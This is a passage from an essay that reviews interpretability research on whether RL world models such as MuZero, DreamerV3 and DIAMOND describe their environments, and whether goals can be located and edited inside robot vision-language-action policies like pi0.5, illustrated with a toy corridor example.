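Tools that look for features have had mixed results. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four designs accounted for 71% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a design that rebuilt the data better without learning the true features. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a tool has found the quantities a network was built to use.

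Methods do better when they are given the variable to look for. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared ways of locating a variable in language models by editing it and checking the output. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons, and the best method used labels to learn which directions to edit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods improved substantially on earlier results in a later competition on the same benchmark. Flexible mappings can also succeed on networks that cannot do the task, so these gains would be more convincing alongside scores on such networks.

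## Whether the learned world model describes the world

The label "world model" needs checking, as do the labels on reward predictors and goal inputs. If we use a tool to look for a description of the world in MuZero's world model and find none, the tool may be faulty, or the model may not contain one. We could compare the corridor planner's map with the cells and walls. But a learned world model predicts vectors whose meaning nobody assigned, so we first need to decide what would count as a correct prediction. A weak standard requires only that the model yield the right values, while a stronger one requires that it track the state of the environment.

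### Getting the values right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, make the weaker standard precise. They treat a model as a reward function R̃ and a transition rule P̃, which may differ from the environment's own R and P. For each policy π, the Bellman operator T_π takes a function v that assigns a number to every state, and looks one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[R(s, a) + γ · v(s′)]

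Here π picks the action a, and P gives the next state s′. Using R̃ and P̃ instead gives the model's own operator, T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

How strict this condition is depends on the sets of policies and functions. Suppose 𝒱 includes a function that is 1 at cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. A model with the right rewards then meets the condition only if it gives the right probability that the next cell is cell 3. When the sets include every policy and every function, only a model identical to the environment meets the condition.

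Proper value equivalence is looser. It requires only that the model and the environment give each policy in Π the same value function:

ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

A model can meet this condition with predictions that never come true. Take the single policy of always going right in the corridor, which gives cells 0 to 3 the values 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Moving right from cell 1 always takes the agent to cell 2, but suppose a model predicts that it takes the agent to cell 3 with probability 9/19 and leaves it in cell 1 with probability 10/19. The average value of the predicted cells is (9 × 1 + 10 × 0.81)/19 = 0.9, which is also the value of cell 2, so the model still gives cell 1 the right value.

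Grimm and colleagues found errors that balance out in this way for every policy at once. In a grid divided into four rooms, one of their models gave the right values for all policies but often predicted diagonal moves, which the grid does not allow. They also prove that a model need not be accurate about anything that doesn't affect value. If the values depend on only one part of the state, the model can assign any behaviour to the rest, such as the lamp in the corridor.

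Such errors don't harm planning if Π is large enough. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Leaving out even one policy removes the guarantee, because that policy might be the best one.

MuZero's training covers far less than this. For a simplified version of its loss, which leaves out the error in the predicted action probabilities, and with an assumption about the smoothness of value errors, Grimm and colleagues show that

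C · E[loss] ≥ ‖v_π − T̃_π^K v_π‖²

where C is a constant, K is the number of steps that the model runs forward in training, and π is the policy that collected the data. Reducing the loss therefore limits the error in value equivalence, but only for that one policy. Adding a loss for stored past policies slightly improved MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games.

If the corridor agent always goes right, its model could predict anything about going left. Suppose it predicts that one step left from cell 2 earns the reward. A planner that relied on this model would compute a return of 1 for *left* and 0.9 for *right*, and would wrongly go left.

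### Tracking the state

The stronger standard comes from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, who call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. They consider deterministic environments, in which f(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Let enc(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s, and let f̂ be the learned dynamics. The conditions are:

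f̂(enc(s), a) = enc(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a

enc(s) ≠ enc(s′) for any two different states s and s′

The first condition requires that encoding a state and then predicting the next encoding gives the same result as letting the environment move and then encoding. The second requires that the encoder lose no information about the state, which rules out an encoder that gives every state the same vector. A corridor model that tracks the cell perfectly but omits the lamp meets only the first condition.

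Neither condition involves reward. A faithful model could therefore be used for any goal that depends on the state, whereas a value-equivalent model has guarantees only for the reward it was trained on.

To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of a recorded episode, then run the model forward for H steps using the recorded actions but no further observations. LRC compares the predicted latent state ẑ_H with the encoding z_H of what actually happened:

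LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

R² is the share of the variation in the encodings that the predictions account for. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. A score of 0% means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average encoding, and a negative score means they are worse. For the second condition, probes measure how much of the physical state can be decoded from the latent state.

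### MuZero away from its own policy

MuZero's model outputs rewards, so researchers can test whether it is value equivalent without interpreting its latent states. Jinke He and colleagues compared the discounted sum of rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true sum. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

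The models were very accurate over short horizons when used to evaluate the agent's own policy. But their errors grew steadily with the horizon, up to the longest one used in training, which was 5 steps in Breakout and 10 in the other two environments. MuZero's models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their training data.

He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate policies saved at another. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. Searching longer with such a model may not find a better policy, because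 the model can't accurately predict how well that policy would perform.

To measure how much the model itself contributes to planning, He and colleagues removed the value network from MuZero's search and estimated values from random rollouts in the model. They compared searches guided by the learned policy with searches that initially treated all actions as equally promising. With the learned model, unguided search had some success in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Guided search beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than it did with the true simulator. In Breakout, guided search with the learned model never beat the policy alone.

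In Cart Pole, the policy guided the search toward sequences where the model's errors were smaller. A habit of going right in the corridor would work the same way, by keeping the planner from acting on the false prediction about going left. He et al. speculate that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies, and much less by helping it find new policies.

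### Decoding MuZero's latent states

Total reward does not show what a latent state contains. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder that turns MuZero's latent states back into observations. They trained agents on small-board Go, Gomoku (in which the first player with five stones in a row wins), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

In the board games, the decoded positions were mostly accurate and stayed so for a few predicted moves, but they were blurry after 20. Decoding was less accurate for the Atari agents, especially with small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder could not reliably show the ball even before the model had predicted anything.

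These agents differed from ordinary MuZero agents in that the decoder's error also shaped their latent states. In the Atari games, Guei and colleagues gave this error a weight of 25 and added a loss that brought predicted latent states closer to encoded ones. An ordinary MuZero agent isn't trained to preserve the picture, so it may well retain even less of it.

MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, which produces latent states for positions that could never occur. In one Gomoku search, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, but the value still favoured Black. Guei and colleagues ran the Gomoku model from the first move of each of 500 games to 100 moves past the end. The values continued to match the real outcome for about ten moves after the game ended. The boards decoded from impossible positions were blurry, so the latent state still encoded who had won,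 which mattered for value, but had lost much of the board.

MuZero can play so well with such a model partly because its search averages many values. In Go, averages over several predicted states had much smaller errors than single values, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Longer searches improved play in both board games, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations.

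Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also trained MuZero to reconstruct observations, using two maze-like games and three simulated bodies. Reconstruction made the models more accurate and usually sped up early learning, but final scores hardly changed. The main exception was swinging up a double pendulum, where a version of MuZero that used search only to compute its training targets earned rewards only if it also learned to reconstruct observations. In the other tasks, agents could reach similar scores whether or not their latent states had to preserve the observations, so the score is a poor guide to what the latent state describes.

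### High scores with poor predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied their two measures to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart (CartPole) and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. For each task, they trained some models on camera images and others on the simulator's position and velocity values. The table shows their CartPole results, with LRC for 10 steps (a fifth of a second) and velocity error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

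| Model | LRC, state input | LRC, images | Velocity error, state input | Velocity error, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could solve their tasks even when their LRC was very low. By contrast, in CartPole with images, LeWM made the most consistent predictions of the three models but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the state directly. Swinging up the pole takes much longer than a fifth of a second, and LeWM has no trained policy to rely on when its predictions drift.

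Across the three tasks, the probes' errors were mostly 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so the model must estimate its velocity from several frames. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave TD-MPC2 the true velocities in CartPole, its LRC rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, but its reward changed little. Giving DreamerV3 the true velocities lowered its LRC to 37.9%.

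LeWM could fail even when its input included velocities. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with the full physical state, scrambled by up to three layers of a reversible transformation. The input still contained everything LeWM needed, but LeWM could solve CartPole only with one layer or none.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of these models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. That fits the results for the image-based models, but LeWM with state input had an LRC of 99.9% even at 30 steps and also did well at the task. The comparison may also be unfair to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, because the test episodes came from a random policy. These two agents had trained on their own experience, while half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random policy. MuZero's model is less accurate for actions its agent rarely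 takes, so some of the low scores here may reflect unfamiliar behaviour in the test episodes.

In a separate experiment that is especially relevant to interpretability, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider let a planner control CartPole using the true simulator instead of a learned model. They then added noise to the simulator's predictions but kept the encoding of the current state exact. Probes decoded the state perfectly at every level of noise, while both LRC and the reward fell. A probe reads one latent state at a time, so it can't detect errors in how the model gets from one state to the next. A probe would also score perfectly on a corridor model that encoded every cell correctly but predicted that *right* leads left.

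### Probing IRIS and DIAMOND

Probing studies of world models have had more encouraging results. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two models that agents use to generate practice games. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it step by step.

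In Breakout, linear probes decoded the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and its vertical position with an R² of 0.58 and 0.57. They decoded the ball's position much better in Pong, with R² values up to 0.97 and 0.98. The probes were also almost perfect for the paddle and score in Breakout, but a probe on the raw pixels was too, so that result is weak evidence about what the models learned. The ball results are better evidence because the pixel probe failed to locate the ball.

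Even the ball result is better evidence of how IRIS encodes the current frame than of how it predicts the next one, because the ball's horizontal position was already decodable with an R² of 0.83 before the transformer processed the tokens.

Zhang also shifted the activations of IRIS along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses these directions. However, Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. Zhang also does not report a comparison with shifts in random directions, which might have had a similar effect.

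### Pong inside the model

Lu and colleagues trained new policies inside the frozen world models of five Pong agents, including DreamerV3, instead of in the game itself. The table shows how the original agents and the new policies scored in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
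| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The models' faults were also visible in the games they generated. When an independent policy was in control, the ball vanished or reversed direction for no reason, or a paddle disappeared or did not respond to actions. The games looked consistent, however, when each agent's original policy was in control. Beyond Pong, Lu and colleagues repeated the training test on 26 Atari games with every agent except DIAMOND, and the new policies did worse in at least 22 of them. Each of these comparisons used a single training run per agent.

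Both studies used DIAMOND. A linear probe could locate the Pong ball almost perfectly in one model, while agents learned Pong poorly inside the other. The two models were trained separately, but we would expect both results if probes can miss errors in a model's dynamics.

Lu and colleagues suggest that these models work mainly by generating variations on the agent's recent experience, and can do so only because training keeps correcting them. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and kept training the policies. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no consistent pattern, so the explanation seems to hold for some of the agents.

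The ball is crucial to the reward in Pong, but it covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out of the picture adds little to the image loss. Penalising errors around the ball more heavily improved the policies trained inside four of the five models. Unlike MuZero's loss, which gives no weight to details that don't affect the reward, a reconstruction loss can give too little weight to details that do.

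### When the actor forgets

A policy can fail to learn inside a frozen model even if the model is good. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks, one after another. The world model continued to train on recordings of the agent's earlier experience. By the end, the average score on the second task had dropped to 0.37 out of 1.

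The world model seemed to have forgotten very little. Its reward predictor distinguished successful steps in the second task from others about as well as when the agent first learned the task. The model was still good at predicting when episodes would end, and the critic still gave high values to states from the old task.

Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to retrain the actor using only imagined rollouts, with no new experience of the real task. DreamerV3's usual learning method failed in all three runs. Retraining worked in all three when Nijjer instead sampled rollouts from the current actor, graded them with the frozen reward and value networks, and trained the actor to imitate the best quarter. The score rose from 0.38 to 0.85 in one run, and from 0.66 to 0.92 and 0.85 in the other two.

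This result complicates the Pong findings, since some of the new policies might have failed partly because of how they learned. But the vanishing balls show that the models were also faulty, and Nijjer's tasks were much simpler and the actors still had some skill.

The recovery is also evidence that the world model contains more than a set of fixed responses. The actor had lost a skill, and a different learning method could restore it using what the model had retained. The hen's call has no content that a chick could store and later use in this way. However, the recovery relied on predicted rewards and values as well as predicted states, so it doesn't show that the model retained a description of the grid separate from the goal.

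Nijjer also found that the latent states drifted as training continued. When he froze the actor and kept training the world model, performance on the old task fell almost to zero because the actor was receiving latent states whose coding had changed. A probe trained at one stage could fail later for the same reason, even if the latent states still contained the information.

Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, looked for the parts of DreamerV3 that store memories and act on them. A subnetwork with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters could preserve the agent's full performance. Edits based on these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. But a subnetwork that preserves performance has to include both the memory and whatever turns it into action, so finding a small one doesn't show which of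 its parts describe the world and which direct the agent.

### Is selective description still description?

MuZero's builders know which network predicts the next latent state, but not whether those states are purely descriptive. Reward determines what the states retain, and MuZero uses them only to pursue that same reward. They therefore resemble the bee's mark for nectar, which looks like part of a map but might also direct the bee to the flowers. So we can't yet treat the label "world model" as ground truth about direction of fit.

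An obvious reply is that selective description is still description. A nautical chart shows water depths and leaves out most of what is on land because sailors don't want to run aground. That goal explains why the chart shows depths, but it doesn't make the chart an instruction. If the chart gives a depth of ten metres where the water is only two metres deep, it is wrong, whatever the sailors want.

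The same reasoning applies to the corridor model that predicts a reward one step to the left of cell 2. This prediction is false and would mislead a planner, even though nothing in training corrected it. The failure of MuZero's unguided search looks similar, since the search relied on inaccurate predictions about actions the agent rarely took. In both cases, whether the model is wrong doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to achieve.

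The reply is convincing about which facts a model includes, but it does not settle what the latent states represent. The model in the earlier example predicts either a jump from cell 1 to cell 3 or no movement. This prediction is always false about the agent's location, but it is correct on average about value, which is all the agent needs if it keeps going right. On Millikan's theory, the truth condition of a representation is whatever must hold for its users to succeed by design. By that test, the prediction describes the agent's value better than its location.

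A description of how much reward to expect is still a description, but whether it is true depends on the goal. If the reward moves to cell 0, a map of the corridor remains true, but a record that cell 3 has a value of 1 becomes false. MuZero's latent states could therefore be descriptive and still depend on the goal, so a tool that finds traces of the goal in them is not necessarily wrong.

MuZero's latent states must also allow the prediction network to output the action probabilities produced by the search, a complication that selectivity does not explain. In the two-button version of the corridor, a latent state might encode the cell and what the buttons do, and the prediction network would then compute which button to press. Or the latent state might already contain something like "press the right button". MuZero's loss allows either, so we would have to examine the trained network to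 find out which it had learned.

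## Finding the goal inside goal-conditioned policies

A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal through a separate input, but its first layer may already mix the goal with the state. In the corridor network, for example, the first layer passes on only the difference between the goal cell and the agent's cell. So a researcher looking for the goal inside such a policy needs to know how many layers deep she can change the representation of the goal without also changing that of the scene.

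The best evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and a written instruction. The instruction is the goal input. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. One such model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, has two parts with 18 layers each, numbered 0 to 17. The first, PaliGemma, is a vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction as tokens. The second, the action expert, reads from PaliGemma at every layer and generates the movements.

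### Supplying a missing goal

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested whether an edit to the activations could stand in for an instruction. They used simulated scenes that allowed several tasks, and replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length. They then edited one layer of the part of the model that reads the instruction, in one of three ways:

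- Patch: replace the activations of the instruction tokens with their averages from runs with the true instruction.
- Gap: add, at each token position, the average difference between runs with the true instruction and runs with the filler.
- Single direction: average the gap over positions and add the resulting vector at every position.

The table shows how often the robot completed the chosen task. A dash means that Grant and colleagues report no result.

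| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler, no edit | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler, patch | 137/150 | 44/50 | – | – | – |
| Filler, gap | – | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Filler, single direction | 113/150 | 0/150 | – | – | – |
| Filler, random vector of the same size | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
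| Filler, another task's edit | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

The edits restored the task in four of the five models. An edit from another task failed, which shows that a successful edit carries information about the particular task and does more than set the robot moving.

The models differ in how they carry the goal. In π0.5, one vector at layer 2 was enough for most episodes, whereas SmolVLA needed a different vector at each position. In X-VLA, the edit also had to cover the image tokens, because the encoder spreads the instruction into them. OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images and instruction in a single stack, hardly responded to the edit.

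Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they computed each edit from runs with the true instruction in the same scene, so it restores a goal the policy could already pursue. The edit also supplies a goal where none is present, so the experiment does not test whether an edit can override a competing instruction. The results therefore meet the standard of control only in an easy case.

### Replacing a goal that is already there

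A harder case is an instruction that names one goal while the edit inserts another. Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, tried this on π0.5. In two of their six scenes there are two black bowls, one on a stove and one on a wooden cabinet, and the instruction specifies which one to put on the plate. They left the text unchanged and edited only the activations of the goal word, such as "stove". They compared three methods:

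- Patching inserted the activation of "wooden cabinet" from a run with the other instruction. The robot switched to the other bowl in 10 of 10 runs, at layers 0 and 5 and in both scenes.
- A difference vector, the average difference between the two goal words, redirected the robot in 5 to 9 of 10 runs. At twice its natural size it did so in 8 to 10. Random vectors of either size never did.
- Sparse-autoencoder edits switched off features selective for the old word and switched on features selective for the new one. At layer 0, the best edits redirected the robot in 20 of 20 runs.

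The sparse-autoencoder edits were the least predictable. With one type of autoencoder, changing 16 features per word worked in all 20 runs from stove to cabinet but in only 8 of 20 from cabinet to stove. Changing a larger set of features worked in 8 of 20 runs from stove to cabinet and in all 20 from cabinet to stove. Random features had no effect in these two scenes. With a second type of autoencoder, random features redirected the robot in up to 17 of 20 runs in another scene, about as often as the chosen features or more often. These random edits were typically 16 to 54 times the size of the real difference between the words, so their success is weak evidence about the features.

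The difference vector worked at or near its natural size, unlike the language-model steering vectors that had to be scaled to 26 or 77 times their natural size. This makes it more likely that the edit changed a representation the policy normally uses.

The experiment does more than fill in a blank instruction, but it doesn't fully set two goals against each other. The edit overwrites the tokens that named the original goal, so that goal can compete only through information already copied from those tokens to other parts of the network. The amount copied grows with each successive layer.

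### The depth at which goal and scene mix

Perales Valdes and Garg then patched π0.5 at successive layers. The table shows the deepest layer at which patching still redirected the robot.

| Tokens patched | Goal differs in location | Goal differs in object |
|---|---|---|
| Goal word | 6 | 2 |
| Whole instruction | About the same | About the same |
| Instruction and camera images | 13 | 13 |

A depth limit has several possible explanations. The action expert reads from PaliGemma at every layer, so a patch at layer 8 cannot undo what the expert has already read from earlier layers. The goal word might still encode the goal at that depth, but with too few layers left to use it. The goal may also have moved into the camera tokens, for example as a mark on the right bowl. Patching the camera tokens as well extends the limit to layer 13 (last row of the table), which fits this last explanation.

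However, the goal may not be separate from the scene at layer 13. The patch replaces everything those tokens carry, so it would work equally well if goal and scene had already merged into a plan for reaching the bowl. The evidence that the goal can be edited on its own covers only the first few layers.

A researcher who edited the layer with the most accurate probe would have edited too late in the network. Grant and colleagues could identify the task from PaliGemma's activations with 56.4% accuracy at layer 0 and 76.4% at layer 13, the peak, but their early attempts to restore a missing goal at layers 9 and 13 failed.

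*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* traces a similar path through another robot policy, MolmoAct2. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), two objects lie at opposite ends of a table and the instruction names one of them. Three separate edits each redirected the robot's first predicted movements towards the other object:

| Layer | Tokens edited | Features changed, on average | Share of the patching effect reproduced |
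|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The noun | 2.2 | 83.8% |
| 7 | Camera image | 20.4 | 84.6% |
| 23 | The token that the model reads its action from | 1 | 99.7% |

These results suggest that the network represents the goal first as a word, then as a mark on an object in the image, and finally as a location. The location representation resembles the bee's mark for nectar. If the network uses this representation only to move the arm, the representation both records where the target is and directs the arm there. Editing it could amount to giving the robot a new goal or a false belief about where the original object is, and the arm would move the same way either way.

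The last layers of π0.5's action expert seem to hold something even closer to an action plan. Grant and colleagues recorded activations from layers 16 and 17 during one task, then inserted them step by step while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The robot's movements followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time over 1,968 episodes, while inserting random vectors of the same size did no better than chance.

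They repeated the test on a real robot arm and moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. With the inserted activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, but without them it reached for the object in its new position. If the insertion had transferred only a goal, the policy could have combined it with the new scene and found the object.

The insertion replaced the whole activation, though, so a separate goal might still exist within it. To look for one, Grant and colleagues inserted only the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that best distinguished the tasks. In most of the pairs they tried, the robot continued its original task. They interpret this as evidence that the goal is separable from the movement. But inserting 15 dimensions associated with movement had just as little effect, so the policy may not depend much on either set.

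### Policies that ignore their goal

An edit to the goal can also fail because the policy wasn't using its instruction. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 96% of episodes in a set of simulated tasks where the scene largely shows what to do. π0.5 completed 31.6% on the same tasks, and only 5.8% where one scene allowed ten different tasks. When Grant and colleagues instructed π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. Yet in the late layers of every model that takes instructions, a linear probe could identify the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. These models therefore pass a decoding test even where the goal has little influence on what they do.

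For the same reason, Perales Valdes and Garg chose scenes in which π0.5's behavior depended on its instruction. In a scene with only one plausible task, a failed goal edit does not show that the researcher edited the wrong place.

Probes can also be insensitive to the goal. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on π0.5 to predict how much of a task remained. The probe was very accurate (R² = 0.95), but its output barely changed when they replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction. It had apparently learned to estimate progress from the images alone.

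A second probe, also trained on swapped instructions, did respond to the change, though its R² fell to 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues had labelled every swapped example as showing no progress, so this probe may partly detect a mismatch between the instruction and the robot's movements. They also tried to steer the policy by shifting its activations along the first probe's direction. The shift did not show up in later layers, and the robot's actions did not change as intended.

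### Goals in mazes

Studies of simpler navigation tasks offer less evidence of control. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on a maze written as text, with the goal marked by a letter. Before the model reasoned about its move, a non-linear probe could classify the maze's cells from the model's activations with about 75% accuracy. After the reasoning, this accuracy fell to 60%, while accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. This is consistent with the idea that an action plan replaces the representation of the map and goal. However, the two sets of activations come from different tokens, and the model can still attend to the earlier ones.

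Arghal and colleagues then patched in activations from mazes with the goal or agent in a different place. None of 456 single-layer patches changed the model's move, while patching all layers always did. Patching the whole maze at every layer is close to giving the model a different maze, so it doesn't isolate a goal. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a similar decline in probe accuracy near the output of a small grid-world model, but that model had to infer its subgoals from behaviour.

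*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines what a policy uses in its goal input. The policies move simulated bodies through mazes, and the input lists the distances from various landmarks to the goal. In the corridor, with cells 0 and 2 as landmarks, the input for goal 4 would be (4, 2). Such an input specifies the goal and also describes the layout.

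Sakib and colleagues corrupted these distances and trained new policies on them. Even when the corruption reversed the order of distant goals, success in one large maze fell by only about 5 or 6 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In the same maze, a richer encoding of the agent's own position raised success from 32% to 84% with one of the two learning methods. The policies seem to have used the goal input mainly as a label for the destination and made little use of the map it contained. This was a training experiment, so it does not show where the goal information goes inside the network.

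Designers can also make the goal input easier to interpret from the start. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) presents a simulated robot arm whose goal vectors correspond to features such as an object's position or a door's angle. This makes the goal easier to read at the input, but later layers may still mix it with information about the scene.

### Double dissociation and recombination

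No study has yet shown a double dissociation between goal and scene in a goal-conditioned policy. To show one in the example with two bowls, a researcher would have to edit the goal and check that the network still represented both bowls in the right places. She would also have to edit the network's representation of where the target bowl is, and check that the robot still aimed for that bowl but reached to the wrong place. Existing studies mostly measure where the robot goes, which either edit would change.

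Grant and colleagues found a related contrast in SmolVLA. Replacing activations in its action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while replacing them in its vision-language part tended to make the robot stall. This result distinguishes choosing a task from carrying out a movement, but not a goal from a description of the world.

No study has shown a policy passing the recombination test unaided either. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, tested π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The policy can put cream cheese in a bowl and put the bowl on a cabinet, but it fails to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. On 20 such new combinations, it succeeded only 9% of the time, and no other model Li tested exceeded 21%.

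Li first averaged the activations of the instruction tokens over demonstrations of each familiar task. Adding a task's average to a run with a blank instruction restored success to between 81% and 94%. For a new combination, Li blended the averages T₁ and T₂ of two familiar tasks. At each step, the method changes the instruction activations h to

h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

where α rises from 0 to 1 during the episode. The edit therefore pushes towards the first task at the start, has no effect halfway through, and pushes towards the second task at the end. With this help, π0 succeeded on 83% of the new combinations.

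The policy thus had the skills it needed, but Li's schedule determined when to switch between them. The test also combined parts of two tasks, while the recombination standard requires combining a goal with a new state of the world. On that requirement, Li found that the models associate an object's name with its position in the training demonstrations, and go to that position even if the object has moved. The failure is not total, since the real arm running π0.5 did reach for an object that had moved 10 to 15 centimetres. But adjusting to such a shift is a much weaker achievement than pursuing a familiar goal in a scene that requires a different plan.

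## World models recoverable from agents trained on many goals

Robot policies such as π0.5 have no part trained to predict what follows from an action. They may still have learned how their world works by practicing on many goals. An agent that can get from any cell of the corridor to any other seems to need something like a map. Two recent results make this idea precise by giving conditions under which a researcher can work out an environment's transition rule from an agent's choices or from its Q-values.

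The result about choices comes from *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), which proves that any agent able to achieve enough multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. A version with a fourth author, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), has a more accurate title, because the theorem shows that a researcher can extract a model from the agent, not that the agent relies on it.

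### The theorem and its assumptions

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy, which maps the history so far and a goal to an action. The theorem places no conditions on the agent's architecture or training.

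A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include alternative sequences. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is called the failure rate. The researcher can then compute an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P from the policy alone, with an error of at most

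|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks as the agent masters deeper goals. It is zero when P is 0 or 1, so the method recovers a deterministic world exactly. For rare events, the error can be large relative to P, so an agent can meet the conditions without having learned about those events.

### How a choice between goals reveals a probability

Suppose the floor of the corridor is slippery, so that moving right from cell 2 succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 2. Episodes no longer end at cell 4. The agent starts in cell 0, and the researcher gives it a goal with two alternatives:

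- Move *left* first, then try *right* from cell 2 ten times and succeed at most k times.
- Move *right* first, then try *right* from cell 2 ten times and succeed more than k times.

The first move commits the agent to one alternative, and the best agent picks the likelier one.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | *right* |
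| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | *right* |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | *left* |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | *left* |

The researcher raises k from 0 and notes where the agent's first move changes. Here it changes at k = 7, so she estimates 7/10, or 0.7. She doesn't need to watch the ten attempts. After the first move, the same behaviour works equally well for both alternatives, since the agent can only keep returning to cell 2 and trying again. The test therefore measures how well the agent judges which outcome is more likely, and hardly measures how well it navigates.

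A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.14 if the agent is perfect. With a hundred attempts, the bound falls to 0.05. An agent with δ = 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8 in the ten-attempt test, so its choices give a less precise estimate of the probability.

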